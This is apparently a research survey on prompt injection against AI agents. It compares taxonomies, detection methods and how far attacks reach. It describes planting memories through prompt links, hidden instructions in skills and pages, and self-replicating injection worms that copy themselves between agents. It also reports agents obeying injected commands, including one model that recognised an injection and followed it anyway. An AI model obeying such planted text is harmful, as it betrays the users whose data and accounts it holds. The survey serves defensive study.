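A tool with a poisoned description is closer to a stored attack than a poisoned web page is. If the agent's software keeps a copy of the description, the payload is in persistent state and the attack is stored. If the software fetches the description again for each session, the payload stays on the tool provider's server, as a poisoned page's text stays on the website's server. But the agent keeps its connection to the tool, so the payload can return in every session, even if the user never visits another website.

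*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case. An attacker hid instructions in a "skill", a file of guidance that a user installs for an agent. The instructions used characters that people cannot see but the model can read. Whenever the user invoked the skill, Claude loaded the file and could run the attacker's command. This attack is stored because the file remains after the session.

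It can even be hard to tell when a session ends. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry called *Thread* for instructions that last for the rest of a chat thread, which may continue for a long time and have several users. A separate entry, *Memory*, covers influence that carries over to new chats.

An attack is session-bound if the software keeps the thread's working context, because the session has not ended, however long the thread lasts. But the attack is stored if the software discards that context and later rebuilds it from a saved transcript. A user who returns to the thread every day might not notice the difference.

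### Counting the clean fits

The table applies both tests to 24 attacks. An attack is a clean fit if exactly one of the web's three names applies to it.

| Attack | Does its influence survive the session? | Does code on the user's device insert the text? | Web name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompt link | No | Unclear | Reflected |
| Claude Desktop link | No | Yes, from the link | Reflected |
| Claudy Day | No | Unclear | Reflected |
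| Reprompt | No | Unclear | Reflected |
| SearchLeak | No | Unclear | Reflected |
| CometJacking | No | Unclear | Reflected |
| CoSnitch: link | No | Unclear | Reflected |
| "Summarize with AI" link | Yes, if the assistant saves the memory | Unclear | Stored |
| AgentForger | Yes | Unclear | Stored |
| False memory in Copilot | Yes | No | Stored |
| CoSnitch: summarised page | Yes | No | Stored |
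| Tainted Memories | Yes | No | Stored |
| AgentPoison | Yes | No | Stored |
| MINJA | Yes | No | Stored |
| Zombie Agents | Yes | No | Stored |
| TicketOracle review | Yes | No | Stored |
| Skill with hidden instructions | Yes | Unclear | Stored |
| HashJack | No | Yes, from the address | Reflected and DOM-based |
| ShadowPrompt | No | Yes, from a script | None fits well |
| ClaudeBleed | No | Yes, from another extension | None fits well |
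| BragJack | No | Yes, from another extension | None fits well |
| Hidden page text read by Comet | No | Yes, from the page | None |
| Instagram message | Only if a later session reads it | Yes, from the page | Stored or none |
| Poisoned tool description | Only if the agent keeps a copy | Unclear | Stored or none |

Seventeen of the 24 attacks are clean fits. This does not show how often the classes fit attacks in general, because researchers tend to publish attacks that seem new, and security firms have a reason to publish attacks their products address.

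The count of 17 clean fits may also be too high. Eight of them start with a website link with a prompt in the address, and an outsider often cannot tell whether the company's server or code in the page copies the prompt. If page code copies it, the attack is DOM-based as well as reflected or stored. The number of clean fits could therefore fall to nine, although neither the attacker nor the victim would notice any difference.

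No attack in the table is purely DOM-based. HashJack comes closest, but it is also reflected because its payload arrives with the user's question. In ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and BragJack, code in the browser supplied the assistant's instructions. "Forged request" describes these three attacks better than a stretched definition of "reflected" would, because the victim did not open a link containing the payload or ask the question that triggered it.

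### The web's own table

Web researchers have similar problems with their own classes. *MatriXSSed* (2025) argues that the table that sorts XSS into stored or reflected, and into server or client, is imprecise for many modern attacks and cannot classify some.

Service workers make some attacks hard to classify. A service worker is a script that a website installs in the visitor's browser and that can answer a page's requests in place of the server. If it builds a page containing the attacker's script, the attack could be classed as server-side, because the service worker is replacing the server, or as client-side, because it runs on the visitor's device.

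An attacker may also be able to send a push message that wakes a dormant service worker and makes it run code. The visitor does not have to open a malicious link or a page containing a saved payload. In another of the paper's examples, one website alters code that a different, vulnerable website has saved in files on the visitor's computer.

*MatriXSSed* proposes describing each attack by the people, software and storage involved, and treating persistence as a matter of degree. This would suit agents well, since a chat thread may last a few minutes or several months. The first test puts a searchable memory in the same class as a file that loads in every session, even though agents in tests by Xie and colleagues reread searched material only about half the time.

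A scale would therefore describe stored attacks better than a yes or no. But the yes-or-no question still helps someone who has just stopped an attack and needs to know whether any of its influence remains.

### Whose words, and where they go

The most common alternative divides prompt injection into direct and indirect. The best argument for this is that it identifies whom a developer should distrust, usually the user in direct injection and a third party in indirect injection. MITRE also uses the division but adds a third kind, in which a user's action or a system event triggers the prompt.

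Prompt links do not fit the division between direct and indirect injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines direct injection as an attack by someone who acts as the user and controls the user's message. In indirect injection, a third party controls other data that the system reads. Reprompt's link put a third party's words into the user's message, so the attack was direct in where the text appeared but indirect in who wrote it. The same is true of "Summarize with AI" links. A developer told only that such an attack was direct might wrongly suspect the user.

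The division also does not show what remains after an attack. For stored attacks, Xie and colleagues record the source of the payload, the persistent state that holds it, the way it returns to the context and the attacker's aim. In a "Summarize with AI" attack, for example, the payload comes from a link, stays in the assistant's memory, returns when the assistant loads or retrieves that memory, and is meant to change a preference. The CoSnitch attack also writes to memory, but its payload comes from a web page, and in Varonis's example the attacker's aim was to plant a false fact.

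This scheme describes how influence passes from one session to another. Its main advantage is that it identifies three points where a developer can try to stop an attack: the source, the saved copy and the path back into the context. It is less informative about session-bound attacks, which have no saved copy and no path back. Xie and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter persistent state directly. This assumption excludes AgentPoison and probably Tainted Memories, although both can affect later sessions.

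Trail of Bits looks at where data can move. It separates four zones: the agent's conversation and local state, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It then names four unsafe movements:

- untrusted text enters the conversation
- private data from the user's websites enters the conversation
- data from the conversation changes something on those websites or in the browser's record of them
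- data leaves the conversation for the internet

The harm depends on which movements an attacker can combine. Untrusted text alone can make an agent give a false answer. If data can also leave, the attacker can steal the conversation. If the agent can fetch private data as well, the attacker may be able to steal the user's mail. In one demonstration, a page made the agent log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter private information.

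With the Trail of Bits scheme, a developer can check what each tool allows, and therefore what an attacker could reach, before anyone designs an attack. But the scheme has no separate zone for saved memory, so a button that plants a lasting recommendation would get the same label as a false answer that disappears with the session.

Villa and colleagues' system, Prismata, sorts the text on a page according to whether it comes from the site's developer, its users, other businesses the site hosts, or outside parties such as advertisers. It removes text that the task does not need and lets the agent read but not click some of the rest. It also disables buttons and links that are irrelevant to the task.

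In the main tests, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. For a poisoned page, knowing who wrote the text is therefore more useful than knowing that the attack doesn't fit the stored, reflected or DOM-based classes.

However, Prismata is designed on the assumption that the site itself is honest, so it would normally treat text from the site's operator as trusted. Khodayari and colleagues found about 1,500 instructions in web pages that were meant to manipulate a reputation, the same general aim as the "Summarize with AI" links. Site operators wrote most of the instructions in their full collection.

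### Sorting by wording

Damianakis and Psounis leave the payload's route out of their scheme altogether. PIAtlas, which they published in October 2026, sorts attacks by how the wording gets the model to comply. Each of its six classes covers a different part of the text that an attacker can change:

- the instruction itself, including a plain command
- the apparent source, for example by imitating a system message
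- how easy the text is to read, for example by encoding it
- the reason to comply, such as urgency or authority
- the situation, such as a game or an imaginary role
- the form of the reply, such as a ban on refusing

One attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis describe poisoned memories and tool descriptions as "new channels carrying familiar constructions". Their best argument is that an attacker can use the same wording in an email, a web page or a saved memory. A defence that recognises the wording could therefore work on every route, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

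PIAtlas also reveals a gap in how researchers test agents that sorting attacks by route would not have shown. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks with 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Only 5% of the benchmark templates disguised their text, compared with 69% of the competition templates, and 35% imitated a trusted source, compared with 76%. An agent could therefore do well on the benchmarks without facing the methods people use against a defended agent.

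In real incidents, though, the route often matters more. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 public cases and found that none used more than three of their classes. All 13 belonged to the class for the instruction itself, but the researchers acknowledge that in many the important trick was the delivery, such as hiding text in a page or sending data out through an image URL.

"Summarize with AI" links show the same limitation. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a page and remember the company as a useful source. The request is an attack only because somebody else put it in the link, and PIAtlas deliberately leaves that fact out of its classes.

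The table compares how the schemes treat three of the difficult cases.

| Scheme | Question it answers | "Summarize with AI" link | Tainted Memories | Hidden text in a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two tests | What remains, and which code let the text in? | Stored, if the assistant saves the memory | Stored | Session-bound, and client-side if the device collects the text |
| Direct or indirect | Is the user the attacker or the victim? | Direct by position, indirect by author | Indirect when the memory loads | Indirect |
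| Xie and colleagues | How does influence pass between sessions? | From a link, through memory, to a changed preference | Probably outside their assumptions | Outside the scheme if nothing survives |
| Trail of Bits | What could the attacker reach? | Untrusted text enters the conversation | No label for the forged write | Untrusted text enters, and data may leave |
| PIAtlas | How does the wording get the model to comply? | Mainly a plain command | Depends on the saved text | Depends on the hidden text |

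### Persistence as one property among nine

Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, combine many of these distinctions in a scheme published in November 2026. It describes each attack by nine properties with two possible values each, which gives 512 combinations. The properties include whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the instruction, and whether the attack waits for a particular condition. The researchers included only properties that affect how a defence has to work.

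One of the nine is whether the payload tries to change something the agent keeps for future tasks. This is close to the first test, and Chang and colleagues give a practical reason for including it. A defence may limit what untrusted text can make an agent do, but once the agent has saved the attacker's rule, that rule may return as trusted guidance, which the limit does not cover. This supports treating stored attacks separately, even for someone who finds the comparison with XSS unhelpful.

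The researchers also used the scheme to examine nine sets of test attacks. Most sets consisted mainly of attacks that do not try to change the agent's saved state. A good result on one of these sets may therefore be weak evidence that an agent resists stored attacks.

Chang and colleagues label an attack by what the attacker intended, so that the label doesn't change when the model behaves differently between runs. They classify the skill with hidden instructions as not modifying the agent, because the payload asks only for a single command. But by the first test it is stored, because the file stays on the system and its instructions can take effect again whenever the user invokes the skill. Someone deciding which files to delete needs to know that the file is still there, whatever the attacker intended.

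None of the nine properties records whether a server or the user's device inserted the text. Chang and colleagues consider only what an outsider can observe or look up about a system, and outsiders often can't see what inserted the text. The omission is therefore not evidence that the second test is useless. A developer can answer the second test by inspecting the code, but for many of the published prompt links an outsider can answer only the first.

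## How does detection differ between the classes?

Detecting an attack requires a copy of the payload or a record of what it did, and the attack's class largely determines who has either.

| Attack | Where the payload is | Who can look | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | In the link, and in the request that the assistant receives | The organisation whose mail or chat system carried the link; the assistant's provider | As long as each keeps its logs |
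| Stored | In saved memories, files or databases | The user, or whoever runs the agent | Until somebody removes it or newer material displaces it |
| DOM-based, such as HashJack | In the address on the user's device, and in the text that goes to the model | The user; the assistant's provider | As long as the browser keeps its history or the provider its logs |
| Hidden text in a page | On the website | Anyone who opens the page | Until the page changes |

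A provider that runs the model can see the most, because a payload has to reach the model to have any effect. But the provider also receives everyone's harmless text and has to find the payloads among it.

### Searching for suspicious links

An organisation can often find a prompt link in its own records. Along with its findings on "Summarize with AI" links, Microsoft published three searches for customers of its security products. One covers links in emails, one covers links in Teams messages, and one identifies users who clicked. The email and Teams searches work in the same way:

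1. Keep links whose domain contains the name of an assistant or its maker, such as "copilot", "claude" or "openai".
2. Extract the prompt from the link's "q" or "prompt" parameter.
3. Report the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

All the real prompts that Microsoft quotes contain "remember" or "memory", so the search would find them. A company could avoid the search by using other words. Microsoft advises users to watch for "always" and "from now on" in prompts, but neither phrase is on the search list. Adding them would catch more attacks but also more harmless links. The list already has this problem, since a link with a question about the future of solar power would match.

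Microsoft designed the searches to find links that write to memory, so they can miss a link that only steals data. Reprompt's link did not need to mention memory or trust. It contained an instruction to fetch an address, but a legitimate "Summarize with AI" link might too. Most of Reprompt's questions came later from the attacker's server, not from the link. Microsoft could have seen those questions as Copilot fetched them, but a customer searching its own email could not.

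After a match, somebody still has to check the user's saved memories to see whether the attack worked, because the user may have ignored the link or the assistant may have saved nothing. The searches can also miss a successful attack, because they cover one week by default and 30 days at most. If a planted memory first causes trouble after two months, the record of the click may be gone while the memory is still there.

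### Rare attacks and false alarms

Anyone can look for instructions hidden in public web pages, but there are a great many pages to check. The 9,676 pages with injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, amount to about one in 124,000 of the 1.2 billion addresses they searched. Suppose a scanner caught every one of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages. For each page with an injection, it would also flag:

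0.01 × 124,000 = 1,240 clean pages

This adds up to 12 million false alarms. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Although the scanner's error rate sounds low, it is far higher than the base rate, the share of pages that contain an injection. The base rate for data theft is lower still. The researchers found attempts to extract secrets or standing instructions on only ten pages, which would mean more than a million false alarms for each.

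Khodayari and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for 3,963 known phrases. Only 20,350 pages contained one, and 9,676 remained after review. The search therefore flagged fewer than one clean page in 100,000, but it misses unusual wording. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections it found, though this may partly reflect the method, because a search for known phrases tends to find similar texts.

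Many of the false matches were tutorials, program code or news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem in its scan of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild* (2026), where most matches from a simple search were harmless. It therefore used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fit the document around it, and people reviewed the results. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no totals, so the base rate can't be calculated from this increase.

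A scanner could also compare what the page displays with what the agent's software extracts, since about 87% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to a person viewing the page. This would not depend on the attacker's wording, although pages contain plenty of hidden text for ordinary reasons.

Scanning an archive has two further limits. A malicious site could show its instruction only to AI agents, so the archive would save a clean copy. The page can also change before anyone investigates. About three months after the October 2025 snapshot, roughly a third of the instructions in page elements had disappeared. Others last much longer. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then. But this figure covers only pages that still had one in October, so it leaves out injections that were removed before then.

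The model reads whatever the site sends to the agent, so it could report an injection. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials and small open models in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

False alarms are a problem for a single user too. If an agent read 100 web pages a day, a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt it about once a day. At the rate found in Common Crawl, the agent would encounter a real injection about once every three and a half years, and the user might well have turned the scanner off by then. Users whom an attacker has targeted face a much higher risk, but the scanner cannot identify them.

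Prompt links are a far smaller set to search than the open web, because only links that lead to an assistant and carry a prompt matter. Microsoft does not say how many prompt links it examined to find its 50 examples. If one in 100 contained an instruction to write to memory, the same scanner would produce about one false alarm for each real attack, instead of 1,240. A scanner can therefore be useful for links even if it makes too many errors to use on the open web.

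### Scanning what an agent saves

A filter can check a stored attack's text when it arrives and again when the saved version returns to the context. Between those checks, someone can inspect what the agent saved.

Xie and colleagues tested four open guardrail models, which are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, at both points:

| Filter | Caught when the attack arrived | Caught when the saved text returned |
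|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Even the best filter missed most of the attacks in the last column. That column covers only attacks that the agent had saved and read again, so two of the filters may score better there partly because they were tested on a different set of attacks.

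These are small public filters. Two have about 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the largest has eight billion. The test is weak evidence about the private systems that large providers use. The detection rates also need to be read alongside false alarm rates, because a filter that flagged everything would detect 100% of attacks.

Better filters could still miss stored attacks, because the text may contain nothing suspicious. "Send invoices to this address for checking" could be a company's real policy or an attacker's invention, and the wording alone does not show which. The agent may also reword the attack when it saves it, which can remove any phrase a filter would recognise. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of memory poisoning, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

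A provider could detect some attempted attacks by searching its logs for an agent's refusals, and then warn the user. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, 71.3% of agents' failures to save an attack were explicit refusals. Searching for refusals would miss successful attacks, however, because they would leave no refusal in the logs.

Users can often read their saved memories, which makes a stored attack easier to inspect than one that leaves no trace. But a planted preference for a certain supplier looks much like a real one. The user may be the only person who can tell that they never expressed it, and they may misremember.

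*MemAudit* (2026) describes a way to search memory after somebody has noticed harmful behaviour. The method estimates how much each saved memory contributed to that behaviour by comparing it with what would have happened without the memory, and looks for memories that do not fit the pattern of the rest. It then ranks the suspicious ones for removal. Removing them made MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary queries, substantially less successful on both short questions and longer tasks.

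MemAudit needs a symptom of an attack, but not a list of known malicious memories. Stored attacks may not produce a symptom, since agents in the MemHarmBench tests often followed the attacker's rule and still finished the user's task normally. An audit that starts with a complaint would miss such a case unless somebody checked the agent's work.

A record of the agent's steps can help trace a symptom back to its source. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) represents inputs, memories and tool calls as a connected graph. In one case, an attacker disguised a command to delete files as a maintenance rule, which the agent saved as a user preference and later carried out. The audit traced the deletion to the saved preference, and then to the outside text that had produced it. This shows that such tracing is possible, but a detection rate can't be estimated from a single case.

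### Tracking text from the browser to the model

The website's logs do not contain HashJack's payload, but if the attacker emailed the link, the message contains the full payload. A mail system that records whole links could have a copy. Microsoft's searches would discard the link at the first step because it leads to a bank or a shop, not to an assistant. Defenders could search all links for unusual text after the "#", but they would again have to look through a very large set.

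Web researchers had a similar problem with DOM-based XSS, where both the payload and the code that mishandles it may be invisible from the server. Lekies, Stock and Johns (2013), in *25 Million Flows Later*, looked for these flaws in the browser, using a technique called taint tracking. They modified Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, to label each character of text from an untrusted source with that source, such as the page's address. The label stayed with the character when page code copied it or joined it to other text. The browser reported any labelled text that reached a sensitive point, such as a call that could turn it into live code.

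On about 504,000 pages from 5,000 leading sites and their links, the browser recorded 24.5 million flows of this kind. A page may make the text safe on the way, so not every flow is a flaw. To find the flaws, the researchers selected flows that an attacker could control directly and ran 181,238 generated test attacks, of which 69,987 worked. After removing duplicates and sites outside the original 5,000, they were left with 6,167 flaws on 480 domains, or 9.6% of the leading sites. Each finding was certain because the test script had run.

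This method finds flaws before anyone exploits them, while the searches and filters above look for attacks. It would suit the first part of HashJack's route, where ordinary code copies the address into the context. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes similar labels for text passing through an agent's software, but has not yet tested them. An outsider could try a cruder test, such as putting a harmless made-up word after the "#" and asking the assistant for the page's full address. If the reply contained the word, the assistant's code must have passed it to the model. A reply without the word would be inconclusive.

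Labels on individual characters are no longer enough once the text reaches the model. The model may paraphrase an instruction, or the instruction may change only which tool the agent uses, so the result may contain none of the attacker's words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence and not only from its content.

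*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker that follows this influence. It uses an agent's logs to trace, after the event, where outside text went, including into memory and back out in a later session. When the agent takes a sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint checks whether any part of the action resembles the outside text in wording or meaning. If not, it replaces the outside text with something neutral and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action. In the mail assistant example, such a tracker could link the attacker's email to the false note, and the note to the invoice sent a week later.

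NeuroTaint was tested on 400 scenarios, and in half of them outside text reached or influenced a sensitive action. It identified 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the others. FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a path exists from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, identified 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that had been reworded several times.

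If real cases are rare, most of NeuroTaint's alarms will be false. It raised 16 false alarms in 200, a rate of 8%. If outside text improperly influenced one run in 1,000, then 100,000 runs would include 100 real cases. NeuroTaint would find about 94 of them and raise about 8,000 false alarms. The rate on ordinary logs could be lower, because the test included clean scenarios that closely resembled real cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed everything NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real cases. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it takes place after the agent has acted.

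*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to block attacks without trying to recognise them. The operator of a trusted website marks each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and specifies who may receive any private information in it. The agent's software carries these labels from the DOM into the context. It hides untrusted text from the main model at first, and asks the user for approval if that text could influence an action such as a purchase.

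SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks on a set of 28 mock websites, even though the attacker could dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted text. SPIDES depends on website operators labelling their pages correctly, and an attacker who found an XSS flaw in a page could change the labels. Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1–86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

The approval requests reintroduce false alarms. SPIDES made an average of 1.84 requests for each attack-free task it completed. The researchers assumed that users would always recognise an unsafe request, but a real user who has approved dozens of harmless ones may not read the next one carefully.

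## How much can one attack of each class reach?

An attack's blast radius is the users, sessions, accounts and data that it can affect. It depends on how many people's agents follow the payload, how many sessions the payload acts in, and how much authority the agent has in each session. An attack can rank high on one of these and low on another. Reprompt and Rehberger's false memory in Copilot each affected one person, but the false memory affected all later conversations, while Reprompt acted in one session and could take almost anything Copilot knew about that person.

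An attack's class is a good guide to how many sessions it can reach, a rough guide to how many users it can reach, and a poor guide to how much authority it can reach.

### How many users

On the web, a stored script that copies itself can reach far more people than the visitors to one page. On 4 October 2005 a user of MySpace, then the most popular social network, added such a script to his profile. *Cross Site Scripting (XSS)*, a Stanford University lecture by Aboukhadijeh, quotes his account of how it worked. Anyone who viewed the profile added him as a friend without meaning to, and the script copied itself into the viewer's profile, where it did the same to the next viewer. He had 73 friends when he decided to release it. According to *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), a paper from a security vendor, the script altered more than a million profiles overnight. It became known as the Samy worm,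 after the term for a program that spreads from victim to victim by itself.

The worm could spread because a visitor's browser could edit the visitor's own profile, which other people then viewed. A payload in an agent's private memory can't spread this way, since normally only one person's agent reads that memory. To reach more people, the attacker has to get the payload into something that several people's agents read.

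Suppose 200 employees use an assistant that searches a shared index of company documents, and an attacker gets a poisoned document into the index. If 30 employees ask a question that retrieves the document, and the assistant follows the payload half the time, the attack affects about 15 people. If the same text were in a team memory that loads in every session, it would affect about 100 people after all 200 had used the assistant once.

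Like that team memory, a code repository can spread one payload to many people. A payload in a project's AGENTS.md, which Codex always loads, could reach every programmer who downloads the project and works on it with Codex.

An attack can also reach many victims when no agent saves anything. Hidden text on a popular web page can reach the agent of everyone who asks about the page. A reflected attack needs a click from each victim, but an attacker can send the same link to thousands of people.

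### Injections that copy themselves

In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built Morris II, a prompt injection that spreads like a worm. The payload made the model repeat the payload in its output, which could carry it to another agent. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that the researchers tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes the work as a laboratory demonstration.

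Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, object that Morris II used simplified email assistants and never gained lasting control of an agent. They attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The attack runs in a cycle:

1. A message in a shared chat persuades an agent to write the payload into its AGENTS.md file, which OpenClaw also loads in every session.
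2. At the start of each new session, the agent carries out the attacker's command, such as collecting information about the computer.
3. A second rule in the file makes the agent pass the payload on whenever it is active in a shared chat, and the cycle starts again with another agent.

Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded. The infected agent could pass on the payload as text, share a link to it, or recommend a malicious skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace. Skills worked best, succeeding 82% of the time. The longest chains reached five hops between agents. They weakened mainly because models reworded the payload when they passed it on as text. A link avoids this because each new victim fetches the original.

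A worm grows if each infected agent infects more than one new agent on average. If each met two uninfected agents and had a 63% chance of infecting each one, it would infect 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 on average, and the worm would spread. If rewording reduced the chance to 40%, the average would be 0.8 and the worm would die out. A busy chat with ten agents could sustain a worm with a much lower success rate.

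Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on an isolated network. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do on the computer, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, made a payload travel three hops between different open-source agent products, also in a laboratory. They targeted files that an agent checks on a schedule for work to do. An agent would read a payload in such a file without any request from a user, and could then post it in a shared channel for other agents to find. To help the payload survive rewording, they used one model to propose versions, another to summarise or paraphrase them as an agent might, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. They withheld the product names and detailed measurements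 while the makers worked on fixes, so their success rates cannot be compared with those for AgentWorm.

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found what it called self-replicating prompt injections. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that an automated attacker, GPT-Red, discovered them in June during the training of GPT-5.6. In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session at the gym. Hidden text in the email told the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end. The assistant did so, and its reply contained the same hidden instruction for the next assistant to read.

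In another example, a false system warning in a dataset made the model delete the report it was writing and copy the attack into a file. In a third, GPT-5.5 followed a series of seemingly relevant messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, until it forwarded the attacker's message. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, also lists code comments as a channel, which would let an injection spread through a repository.

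Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the attacks had no effect outside simulated tools. OpenAI knew of no real incidents in late September, and it now trains future models to resist such attacks. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Worms* that Anthropic also identified AI worms as a new threat in October.

The email example shows why the stored class is only a rough guide to how many users an attack can reach. The assistant that sends the Spanish reply need not save anything, so the attack can be session-bound for that assistant, yet it still spreads because the reply puts a copy in someone else's mailbox. To estimate an attack's reach, a defender needs to know whether the agent has a memory, where it can write, and whose agents read what it writes.

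### How many sessions

A stored attack can act in many sessions, and the average rates measured by Xie and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the extra chances are worth. The agents in their benchmark saved 77.4% of attacks. Once an attack was saved, its chance of success in a later session was the incorporation rate multiplied by the activation rate:

0.863 × 0.646 = 0.557

The saved attack therefore fails in a given session with a probability of 0.443. If sessions are independent and nobody deletes the saved text, the chance that it fails in all of *n* sessions is 0.443ⁿ. The chance that an attempted attack succeeds at least once is then:

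0.774 × (1 − 0.443ⁿ)

This gives 43% after one session, 62% after two and 76% after five. It cannot exceed 77.4%, because the agents did not save the other attacks.

The 43% for one session is slightly higher than the 41.9% that Xie and colleagues measured, because models that saved more attacks tended to act on a smaller share of them. In the shopping tests, for example, GLM-5.1 saved 37.0% of attacks and acted on every one it read again. Llama-3.1-8B saved 96.3% but acted on only 39.6% of those it read again. Their actual success rates were 34.6% and 28.4%, an average of 31.5%. Multiplying the averages of their three rates instead gives 39%, because this combines Llama's high saving rate with GLM's high acting rate. The gap is smaller across all five models, partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro often saved attacks and often acted on them.

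The average also hides the difference between saved text that always loads and text that the agent has to retrieve, which came back only about half the time. If the write and activation rates were the same for both kinds, the chances of at least one success would be:

| Later sessions | Average of all storage | Loads every time | Has to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 62% | 68% | 42% |
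| 5 | 76% | 77% | 66% |
| 10 | 77% | 77% | 76% |

Storage that the agent has to search delays the attack more than it prevents it. A "session" here, as in the benchmark, includes a request that the planted text could affect, so someone who uses an assistant every day may go weeks without one if they don't raise the subject of the planted memory.

The weakest assumption is that sessions are independent. Xie and colleagues tested only one later session, so their results do not cover the next four. If every attack that failed the first time also failed every time after that, the chance would stay at about 43% however long the text remained. The true figure for five sessions is therefore between 43% and 77%. In the coding-agent tests by Gadgil and colleagues, one task could raise or lower the chance of success in the next, which suggests that the figure varies with the payload.

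The assumption that nobody deletes the planted text matters less than it might seem, because much of the risk comes early. If a user deleted the text after two sessions, the attack would already have had a 62% chance of success.

These figures do not show that a reflected attack is less likely to succeed in its single session. The model receives a reflected payload straight away, so the attack does not depend on the agent saving the payload and later retrieving it.

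### How much authority

The Samy worm reached a million people but had limited power over each of them. It could edit a victim's MySpace profile but could not read the victim's email on another site, because the same-origin policy prevents a script on one site from reading another site's pages.

The policy applies even within a single page. A page can contain a frame, an area that displays material from another site, such as an advertisement. The browser stops code in either the advertisement or the surrounding page from reading the other.

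A browser agent often has to cross the boundaries between sites to be useful, for instance to compare prices in two shops. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser with the same context and data as the user. If such an agent follows injected instructions, the attacker can use the accounts the user is logged in to.

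Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far this goes by building harmless pages on two separate sites and opening them in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
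| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read another site's frame and type into a page can carry data between sites. For example, a malicious advertisement could tell the agent to copy the surrounding page into a form that sends it to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this kind of theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions between the outer page and the frame. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the abilities the attack needs, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them.

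Their injections were deliberately simple. In one test, they asked each agent to do what the page instructed, which is easier than making an agent obey a page against the user's wishes. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a good reason not to use the study to measure how often attacks succeed, but it does not affect the table, which shows what an attacker could use after an injection had worked.

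The same hidden instruction could make Firefox's assistant write a false summary or make Atlas send a private page to a stranger. Both attacks would be session-bound, but they would do very different amounts of harm.

Chat history can also carry text from one site to another. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, it listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages the researchers had visited. They warn that a fake bank page could plant a false phone number in the same way, and the agent could repeat it later when the user asks how to contact the real bank. The page would not need to contain any instructions, so this would not be a prompt injection.

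In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues tried the same attack on two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. Modern browsers use site isolation, which runs each site in a separate process with its own memory, so that an attacker who takes over one site's process cannot reach the others. The agent runs in another process, which receives the user's requests and can access many sites.

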